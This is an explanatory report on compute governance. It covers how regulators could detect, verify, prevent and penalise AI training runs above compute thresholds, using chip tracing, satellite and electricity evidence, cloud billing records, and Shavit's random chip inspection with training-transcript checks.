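# Detection, verification, prevention and penalty in compute governance

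## Rules on training compute and the four functions they need

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power used to develop it. "Compute" means that computing power, or the chips that supply it. A typical rule sets a compute threshold above which a developer must report a project, put the model through safety tests, or not train it at all. Enforcing such a rule can require four functions: detection (noticing that a large training run exists), verification (proving to others what it was), prevention (stopping it before it finishes), and penalty (punishing the violator afterwards). These functions call for different technology and institutions, and a government that is good at one may be unable to perform another.

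### What a training run is and how to count it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of data, compares its predictions with the right answers, computes how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly before taking the next batch. One run involves thousands or millions of these updates, according to Shavit (2023) in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed design for checking compliance with rules on training. Developers usually train in stages, starting with pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, using large amounts of it. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant, as Anthropic's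 chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP per second a speed. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. The total follows from a simple product:

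training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

According to the same article, there is no agreed standard for which compute counts toward the total. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and later stages, while the EU AI Act counts every activity meant to improve the model before release. A developer close to a threshold can therefore argue over whether a model exceeds it.

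Large training runs need many chips because each chip can do only a small share of the work in a reasonable time. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point for AI hardware, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips for weeks or months. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights and has to exchange results with the others at every update. This requires very fast links between chips, which gaming hardware lacks, so the largest runs take place on specialised chips in data centres. Developers can also increase a run's compute by training for longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer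 training.

Running a single copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Shavit warns that once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. This is a large part of the case for regulating training, when the computing is largest and concentrated in the fewest places.

### Why chips are easier to regulate than data or code

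Compute is one of several inputs to AI, alongside data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these inputs and finds that compute stands out on four properties.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and the building around a large cluster can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and a power allocation. Compute is also excludable, because a chip doing one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. Data and algorithms are not excludable in this way after publication, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

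Chips are quantifiable too, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent, and civil liberties rightly limit a state's control over where people work and what they think about.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Chip design looked equally concentrated when Sastry and colleagues wrote, with Nvidia holding over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The TPUs that Broadcom builds with Google are now a large second source of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026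 alone at about 2 million H100-equivalents, each being the amount of hardware that matches one H100 in performance. Outsiders can produce such a figure, which is evidence for quantifiability, although a count of shipments does not show where the chips are.

All four properties describe the hardware and don't show what it is doing. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that most large data centres house general-purpose machines, so even correctly identifying the building doesn't establish its use. Shavit adds that a permitted and a forbidden training run need the same chips and differ at most in code and data, so a regulator who knows where every chip is may still not know whether anyone has broken a rule. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem with centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or, if run longer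 and in another configuration, material for a bomb.

### Detection, verification, prevention and penalty

Suppose a country bans training above some compute threshold. Detection means obtaining a sign that a large training run or an undeclared stock of chips exists, as when an analyst spots an undeclared data centre in satellite images. Verification means establishing whether the developer kept the rule, in a way that parties who do not trust each other accept, as when inspectors use the site's records to prove what its chips trained. Prevention means making a forbidden run impossible or stopping one before it is complete, as when the regulator cuts the site's power mid-run. A penalty is a loss that the violator suffers after the violation, such as a fine on the site's owner. Prevention and penalty together make up enforcement, which is whatever makes a rule bind. The party that checks compliance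 is the verifier, and the party that has to show its compliance is the prover.

Described this way, the functions form a sequence, but a regime can have any one of them without the others. An intelligence agency may count every large data centre in a rival country and learn nothing about the models inside. Verification can also exist without detection. In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally record part of the model in their memory, and inspectors match those records to the developer's account of its training. Some chips would have to stay exempt because no one can yet reliably tell AI training from other heavy computation, so the guarantee covers only chips that the party being inspected opens to monitoring. Even with flawless records from those chips, inspectors would learn nothing about computation in other data centres.

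Prevention can work without the other three functions. A ban on chip sales, for example, keeps a would-be buyer from training a large model even if the seller's government never learns what the buyer intended. Penalties can also be used alone, as when one state imposes tariffs on another over a suspicion it never proves.

| Function | When it acts | What it must know | Whom it must convince | What it can still change |
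|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Before, during or after a run | That a large site, stock of chips or run exists | The verifier's own analysts | Where the verifier looks next |
| Verification | During a run or afterwards | Which training the chips performed, and how much compute it took | Parties that do not trust one another | Whether those parties agree on what happened |
| Prevention | Before a run or in the middle of it | Which chips or buyers to cut off, and by when | Whoever controls the chips, the power supply or the sale | Whether the model comes to exist |
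| Penalty | After the violation | Who is responsible, and for what | A court, or the states that would carry out a sanction | The violator's costs and other developers' expectations |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that verification could detect non-compliance, deter deliberate violations and build confidence. Building confidence also helps the honest prover, who gains a way to show rivals that they have nothing to fear. A satellite image of the prover's building does not provide this reassurance.

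Sastry and colleagues instead divide compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is the ability to understand who develops and uses AI, and how. It covers both detection and verification, with examples ranging from estimates based on public information to monitoring what chips compute. Combining the two does little harm for a regulator who can demand documents, but between rivals, most of the problem may be turning a detection into evidence that the other side must accept. Allocation means steering compute towards some actors and projects, for instance through subsidies for beneficial research. It has no direct counterpart among the four functions, though withholding chips can serve as prevention or as a penalty, as Sastry and colleagues also note. They define enforcement as the ability to respond to violations, but several of the mechanisms they list under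 it act before a violation, including physical limits on the links between chips and joint control by several parties over risky runs. Separating prevention from penalty makes this difference in timing clear.

### Firms under a government, and states checking each other

Shavit distinguishes domestic from international oversight by the relationship between verifier and prover. In domestic oversight, a government checks companies on its own territory. It can require them to keep records, as it does with financial transactions, and impose civil and criminal penalties on those it catches. In international oversight, states or an international body check other states and the firms within them. The verifier has no police or court with power over the prover, and its access depends on the prover's consent. States sometimes consent, as Russia did under the START treaties when it let American inspectors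 examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

A state is also harder to check than a company. It may employ hackers and hardware specialists to defeat the monitoring, or make several firms each contribute a small share of their chips to one hidden run. Shavit's design assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a prover that is willing to break the rule but only if it can still appear compliant. That assumption is reasonable for a company within reach of a prosecutor, but it holds for a state only while the consequences of exposure outweigh the value of the finished model. A state that judges otherwise can attempt a breakout, in which it openly abandons the rule and races to finish before others respond. Better detection does not remove that option.

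### A worked example

Some numbers make the timing concrete. Let the limit be 10^26 FLOP and let the prover own 100,000 chips, each of which delivers 10^15 operations a second at full use. One chip then performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. The prover secretly assigns about 38,600 chips to a forbidden run and leaves the others on legitimate work:

38,600 chips × 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day × 30 days ≈ 10^26 FLOP

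The run reaches the limit on day 30 and twice the limit on day 60. In Shavit's inspections, a record from a chip's memory on day 20 does not prove a violation, since the prover could still have stopped before the limit, and a record from just after day 30 is unlikely to exist. Shavit therefore promises to catch, with high probability, only runs that go on to twice the limit, and uses a formula to calculate how many chips inspectors must sample.

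Assuming full use overstates how fast a violator could reach the limit, because real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of full speed, the same cluster would need 75 days. But a prover who ran all 100,000 chips at full use would need less than 12 days.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is large by 2026 standards but far from a record. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, and estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer and higher New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is nearly ten times the example's limit. Epoch AI estimates that one American data centre, the New Carlisle site that Amazon operates for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000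 H100s. At full use, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours.

Yet a limit of 10^26 FLOP would miss many advanced models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already argued that rules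 tied to the scale of pretraining would become less effective if capabilities began to come from elsewhere.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. Under the example's assumptions, a prover could reach that threshold in 30 days with about 3,900 chips, less than 4 per cent of its stock, or in three days with the original 38,600. A lower limit covers more of the models that matter, but the verifier must then either detect a run that uses far fewer chips or stop one that finishes much sooner.

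## Detecting large training runs and hidden chips

The violator in the worked example needs about 38,600 chips for a month. If the chips are in a data centre that the verifier already knows about, the verifier has to find out what they are computing, using bills, hardware readings and inspections. If they are in an undeclared building, the verifier first has to find it. Undeclared chips and data centres are called hidden capacity, and verifiers search for them using trade records, satellite images, electricity use and informants.

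*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they contain more measures for monitoring known facilities than for finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as a threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor known chips individually at any threshold, and as a last resort they can cut power to the whole site. But a lower threshold makes the hidden sites smaller, and more ordinary buildings look just like them.

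### Tracing chips from the factory to their owners

A search for hidden chips can start from an estimate of how many AI chips exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates this from chipmakers' revenue, chip prices, analysts' figures and press reports. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable, because Nvidia has disclosed shipments of its two main recent chip families, and those for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. In most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

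A companion dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, assigns the chips to companies. From these figures Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. The unit appears to be the H100-equivalent, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* equates Google's 5 million H100-equivalents with roughly a quarter of the world total. The largest owners are easy to trace, and five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own over 70 per cent of all AI compute. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group. The rest belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

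Knowing who owns a chip is not the same as knowing where it is. Epoch AI also catalogues large data centres, but when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the listed sites housed only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. Coverage has since improved. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the July 2026 edition lists more than 60 sites, some still under construction, with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's AI compute. A government that can demand permits and company accounts should do better than a research institute working from public sources. But Epoch AI's estimate for China excludes smuggled chips, which are among those a verifier would most want to find.

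Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing could reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to about a million, which would put an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound would be very loose, because a million H100s at full use would reach 10^26 FLOP in 28 hours. The 38,600 chips in the worked example are about 0.2 per cent of the world total, far less than the margin of error in the sales estimates, so nobody would notice from those estimates if they went missing.

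Production records would be much more exact, and governments could require them. Chipmaking is concentrated at TSMC, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An inspectorate could therefore count chips at a handful of plants, follow each one to a registered data centre, and use later location checks to confirm that it stayed there. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this worked, the verifier would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards.

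That one search would still have to cover every chip sold before tracking began. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, today's chips would provide less than a tenth of the total in two years. But their smaller share would not matter for a rule with a fixed limit, because a hidden cluster that can perform 10^26 FLOP in a month today will still be able to do so in two years.

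### Satellite images and electricity use

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and much of its cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal facilities down to about 10 megawatts, which they put at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify closer inspection.

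The chance of detection drops sharply for facilities below 10 megawatts. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each facility size and, next to it, the time such a facility would need to reach the two limits from the worked example if every chip ran at full speed.

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
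|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 116 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 32 years | 3.2 years |

Satellites can detect violations of a 10^26 FLOP limit fairly well, because a violator who wants to finish within a few months needs a facility near or above the size that images reveal. At 10^25 FLOP, however, a site with a thousand H100-equivalents could finish in under four months and would look like a mid-sized commercial building. Lowering the threshold, as Anthropic recommends, would therefore make many possible violations undetectable by satellite. Training spread over many small sites also weakens detection, a problem that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses.

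The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source project, a data centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The four it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test shows little about facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide facilities. If a prover is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal.

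More efficient hardware also weakens the limit, because the outward signs depend on power and heat, while the rule counts computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents on 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million on 1.9 gigawatts two years later. This is an increase from roughly 500 to 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that pace, a site just small enough to escape notice could hold nearly twice as much compute after two years.

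Electricity records are a second source of evidence. A data centre's power draw is high and nearly constant, unlike that of most offices and shops. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the 38,600 chips in the worked example would need about 50 megawatts, and the 3,900 chips that could reach the lower limit in a month would need about 5.

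Many other electricity customers also have flat loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, a data centre also resembles millions of ordinary commercial customers. Electricity use therefore works best as a check on sites already suspected on other evidence.

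Detection methods also differ in the access they require. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval. Any state with satellites can photograph another state's territory, but the meter readings belong to the local utilities. Between rivals, the verifier may have only satellite images at first.

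### Suppliers, employees and informants

Other people's records can also reveal large projects. A data centre contains many specialised components besides AI chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find undeclared sites. News reports and social media posts about construction can help too. For sites that the prover has declared, the paper borrows a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities. A similar check of a data centre could establish that the building has no hidden room for a second cluster.

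Employees can reveal what a building is used for, which photographs can't show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and the people close to them, and financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and expect a verifier could have them in place within a year. Most hardware-based methods would first need new firmware or new chips.

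It is hard to say how much human sources add, since they depend on someone deciding to talk. Koopmanschap and Barten note that small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer records, so human sources become scarcer at about the size where satellite images can no longer detect a facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is also cautious about comparisons with the secret weapons programmes that intelligence agencies have uncovered. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research, unlike a frontier training run, needs relatively few chips.

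### Why most alarms are false

A method that finds nearly every violator can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a country has 10,000 facilities that might be data centres, and five of them are breaking the rule. A test flags 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

violators flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

innocent facilities flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

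share of alarms that are correct: 4.75 / (4.75 + 100) ≈ 4.5%

About 95 of every 100 alarms are therefore false, even though the test is rarely wrong about any one facility. Innocent facilities outnumber violators by two thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are violators. Clymer's classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test, but a verifier would also need to know how many factories and hospitals it mistook for data centres.

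Narrowing the search to facilities above 10 megawatts makes the alarms more reliable. If there are about 1,000 such facilities, and the same five violators are among them, 32 per cent of the test's alarms are correct. Adding a second test of the same quality to the original, wider search helps more. Applied to the 105 or so facilities that the first test flagged, it would leave about 4.5 violators and one innocent facility, so 82 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. This holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has both large cooling equipment and a flat electricity load, so it could easily trigger both tests.

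A domestic regulator can tolerate a hundred false alarms because it can send someone to check them. When one state monitors another, checking an alarm may require asking to enter a sensitive site, and the other state will soon refuse if 19 out of 20 alarms are false.

### What cloud providers can infer about known chips

Someone other than the developer often already has useful records on chips in known data centres. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. At the end of 2025, the two together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, a little under half the total for the five leading developers in the dataset.

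*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a cloud provider can learn about a job without reading the customer's code or data. Billing records show which hardware the customer rented and for how long. Multiplying the hardware's speed by the rental time gives the most compute the customer could have used on any single job. The customer can hardly falsify this figure, because the provider measures it. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent of full speed. That looks somewhat high, since about 38,000 would be enough if each chip's full speed is 10^15 operations a second. On either estimate, very few customers rent enough hardware for such a run, and the provider can use billing records to rule out the rest.

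The bills are much less informative about the largest customers. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 operations in about 16 hours at full use, and roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving users. The provider therefore has to look at the type of job as well as its size to find one large training run.

Hardware readings give some indication of whether a job is a large training run. During large-scale training, tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, while little traffic passes between the cluster and the internet. Six cloud providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they and others often already collect such measurements to improve their services. A provider could set thresholds by hand or train a classifier on past jobs. In one experiment, classifiers trained on a dataset of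 more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures. Other classifiers did about as well using only measurements of power draw.

Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups, and real customers vary much more. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when each mistake can mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Accuracy would also fall if customers had a reason to disguise their work. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that customers declare what a large job is for, and that the provider compare the declaration with the readings and follow up doubtful cases. This seems the more promising use of the classifier, since it only has to check a specific statement rather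 than identify every job from scratch.

A developer could also divide one run among several accounts. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that providers could probably recognise such a run if they verified their customers' identities and reported large jobs to each other or to a central body. No such body yet covers the main jurisdictions, and creating one is a political task.

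Cloud monitoring has a gap when the developer and the provider are the same company. Google and Meta supply computing power to their own AI divisions, so they would be keeping records on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the rules to treat this internal use like any other customer's. The law would then cover it, but the regulator would still have to audit the records.

American law may also restrict what the state can ask of providers. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that a provider that monitors customers' data for no purpose of its own may count as an agent of the government. The Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, would then apply to the provider. The article suggests that usage metrics may enjoy less protection than encrypted content. If so, collecting bills and hardware readings is legally safer than inspecting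 the contents of a job.

### Inspecting a random sample of chips

Cloud records are only as trustworthy as the company that keeps them, and a rival state is unlikely to accept them. Shavit's scheme instead relies on weight snapshots, which are records each chip makes of the model in its memory. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly interrupts the work at random moments to take these snapshots, so the owner cannot prepare for them.

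The snapshot goes into the owner's storage, which keeps the model confidential. The firmware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data will produce, and saves it where the owner cannot change it. The verifier can later ask for the snapshot behind a hash, and the owner cannot substitute a different one. The verifier then compares the snapshot with the owner's training transcript, the record of how the owner trained the model, to find out whether it came from a forbidden run.

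Inspectors choose chips at random from a list of all the prover's chips. They visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site, which may suit a prover who does not want foreign inspectors on site. They check the serial number, which confirms that the prover still has the chip. Then they read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Chips could report their hashes remotely at less cost, but hardware security experts generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. Most such attacks damage the chip, and an inspector can find the damage.

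Because a single chip can give the run away, inspectors need only a sample. How many chips they need follows from these quantities:

- H is the limit, in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip performs in a day.
- C is the number of chips that the prover owns.
- T is the number of days over which the run performs H FLOP.
- f is the average number of snapshots that a chip takes per day.
- T_m is the length of one inspection period in days, and also the time within which the verifier wants to catch a finished run.
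- p is the probability of detection that the verifier wants.
- s is the number of chips to inspect in each period.

A run that performs H FLOP in T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip drawn at random took part in it with probability H/(aTC). The chip must also have taken a snapshot. With snapshots at random times, the probability of at least one in T_m days is 1 − e^(−f × T_m). The product of the two is the chance q that one inspected chip exposes the run:

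q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

All s inspections fail with probability (1 − q)^s. The verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p, and solving for s gives Shavit's formula:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (T_m / T)

The last factor reduces the number when a run lasts for several inspection periods, because inspectors then have several chances to catch it.

In the worked example, H is 10^26 FLOP, a is 8.64 × 10^19 and C is 100,000. Shavit's guarantee covers runs that go on to twice the limit, so the incriminating snapshots come from the second month, and T is 30 days. Let each chip take 0.1 snapshots a day, or one every ten days on average, and let the verifier inspect every 30 days:

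H/(aTC) = 10^26 / (8.64 × 10^19 × 30 × 100,000) ≈ 0.386

1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 0.950

q ≈ 0.386 × 0.950 ≈ 0.367

s ≥ log(0.1) / log(0.633) ≈ 5.04

Inspecting six of the 100,000 chips each month is enough for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. So few are needed because the violator has to use more than a third of its chips. With the lower limit of 10^25 FLOP, a violator needs only about 4 per cent of them, and inspectors have to examine 62 chips a month. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to make about 24,300 inspections a year, almost a quarter of the stock. Random inspection therefore takes little effort for runs that are large relative to the prover's holdings but quickly becomes impractical for small ones.

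A prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit finds that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, because each chip goes through more rounds of inspection. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. A verifier that wants to catch a run before it reaches the limit can apply the formula to a fraction of H and inspect continuously, though this requires more inspections.

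Random inspection works only if the list of chips is complete, which depends on the search for hidden chips. The chips on the list also need suitable firmware. Shavit warned in 2023 that many of the chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and that upgrading them might be impossible. Those chips limit how small a run the scheme can reliably detect.

Shavit also estimated the size of a worldwide inspectorate. Because a state could make several firms contribute chips to one run, an international verifier would treat all the world's chips as a single stock and sample from it. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, more than five times the number in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere within 30 days, with 90 per cent probability, would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would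 require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

The world's stock of chips has already passed the equivalent of 30 million H100s that Shavit assumed. The figures Liang reports imply a total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. There are about 20 million physical chips, according to a New York Times article quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. That is twice as many as Shavit expected, but the average chip is slower than Shavit assumed. In the formula, the number of inspections rises in proportion to the chips' combined speed, so today's stock would require about 340 inspectors.

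That is still a modest organisation, but it would have to grow quickly. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grows at the same rate, the verifier will need about 850 inspectors by mid-2027 and more than 2,000 a year later to enforce the same limit of 10^25 FLOP. Enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP would take a tenth as many.

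## Proving what was computed

If inspectors find the 38,600 chips from the worked example and know that they ran at full load for a month, they still don't know whether anyone broke the rule. The chips may have trained one model past the limit, but they may also have trained ten smaller models, answered users' questions or simulated the climate. Some rules also depend on more than size. Shavit gives the example of a rule that applies to models that have had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning in writing code, and forbids developers to train them beyond a certain score on agreed benchmarks. Satellite images and power readings can't show whether a developer has followed such a rule.

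An innocent prover has a problem too, because it must show a negative. Complete records of every permitted job don't rule out another job that left no records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore breaks compliance down into four claims, all of which the verifier has to confirm:

- The declared jobs ran as the prover described them.
- Those jobs kept the rule.
- The known data centres ran no other large jobs.
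- There are no hidden data centres.

The search for hidden capacity deals with the last claim, and the other three concern chips the verifier already knows about. A prover who wants to cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the four checks together are only about as likely to catch a violation as the weakest one is.

### Checking a training transcript

A weight snapshot holds only one chip's slice of the model. The slice is useless on its own, because the verifier doesn't know the rest of the model or how many other slices there are. But it contains millions or billions of numbers, and almost nothing except the original training would produce exactly those numbers. Even if a slice had only a million numbers with two possible values each, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible slices. A prover who supplies a full history that leads to the right slice has therefore probably supplied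 the true history.

That history is the training transcript. It contains the settings (including the code and the random seed), the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at regular intervals. The check has four steps:

1. **Commitment.** The prover gives the verifier hashes of the settings, of each piece of data and of each checkpoint, which fix the files without revealing them.
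2. **Matching.** For each snapshot that a chip recorded, the prover names the transcript it belongs to and the point in the training when the chip took it.
3. **Re-running.** The verifier selects pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A computer loads the first of each pair, repeats the updates that led to the second, and compares the results. If a snapshot falls within the segment, the repeated training must also reproduce the snapshot.
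4. **Checking the rule.** Once the transcript has passed, the verifier uses it to count the training compute, examine a random part of the data or test the finished model on benchmarks.

The comparison in the third step takes this form:

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

W(i+k) is the transcript's checkpoint k updates after checkpoint i, and W′(i+k) is the result of repeating those k updates. The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is the largest distance the verifier accepts. Re-running the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only a sample of segments. Shavit took this procedure from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues designed in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model that someone else claimed.

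The prover will not want to show a rival its data and weights. Shavit proposes running the check on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have approved and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The prover loads the real files, and the cluster checks that they match the hashes and outputs only whether the prover passed. A failure leads to an investigation. Refusing to take part also counts against the prover, as it would in a financial audit.

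These checks also burden permitted work. A slice doesn't show whether the run was large or small, so the prover needs a transcript for every training job on a sampled chip. Each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. Shavit expects the overhead to grow in proportion to the prover's computing, and thinks provers would accept 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent.

### Forged transcripts

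Re-running a sample of segments works well against a transcript with many false ones. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments, the prover has faked 100 of them, and the verifier re-runs 22 at random:

chance of finding a fake = 1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%

Re-running 22 segments takes about 2 per cent of the compute of the original training. But the prover could forge a record by joining the first half of one real run to the second half of another. Only the segment at the join would be false, and the 22 re-runs would have about a 2 per cent chance of including it. To catch this forgery nine times out of ten, the verifier would have to repeat 90 per cent of the training.

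To detect such joins, the verifier can apply a test that takes little compute to every segment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends several that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023. One looks for sudden jumps in the weights. Another checks whether the model at a given checkpoint does unusually well on the data that the transcript lists just before it, as models do on data they have just seen. If it doesn't, the model probably trained on something else. This test only requires running the model, which takes much less compute than training it.

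A violator could also report one long run, say of 10^26 FLOP, as a series of shorter ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can reproduce them. The prover could also deceive the verifier by picking training examples in an order that steers the model towards chosen weights. A rule that fixes the order at random prevents this.

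The code itself may be false. It could copy finished weights out of the "data" and present them as the result of training. One defence is to let the prover's code compute only certain parts of each update, while the verifier's own program connects them in the form that real training takes:

new weights = old weights + a simple function of the gradients

The gradients are the numbers that show how each weight should change to reduce the error. The verifier can check them by calculating them a second way.

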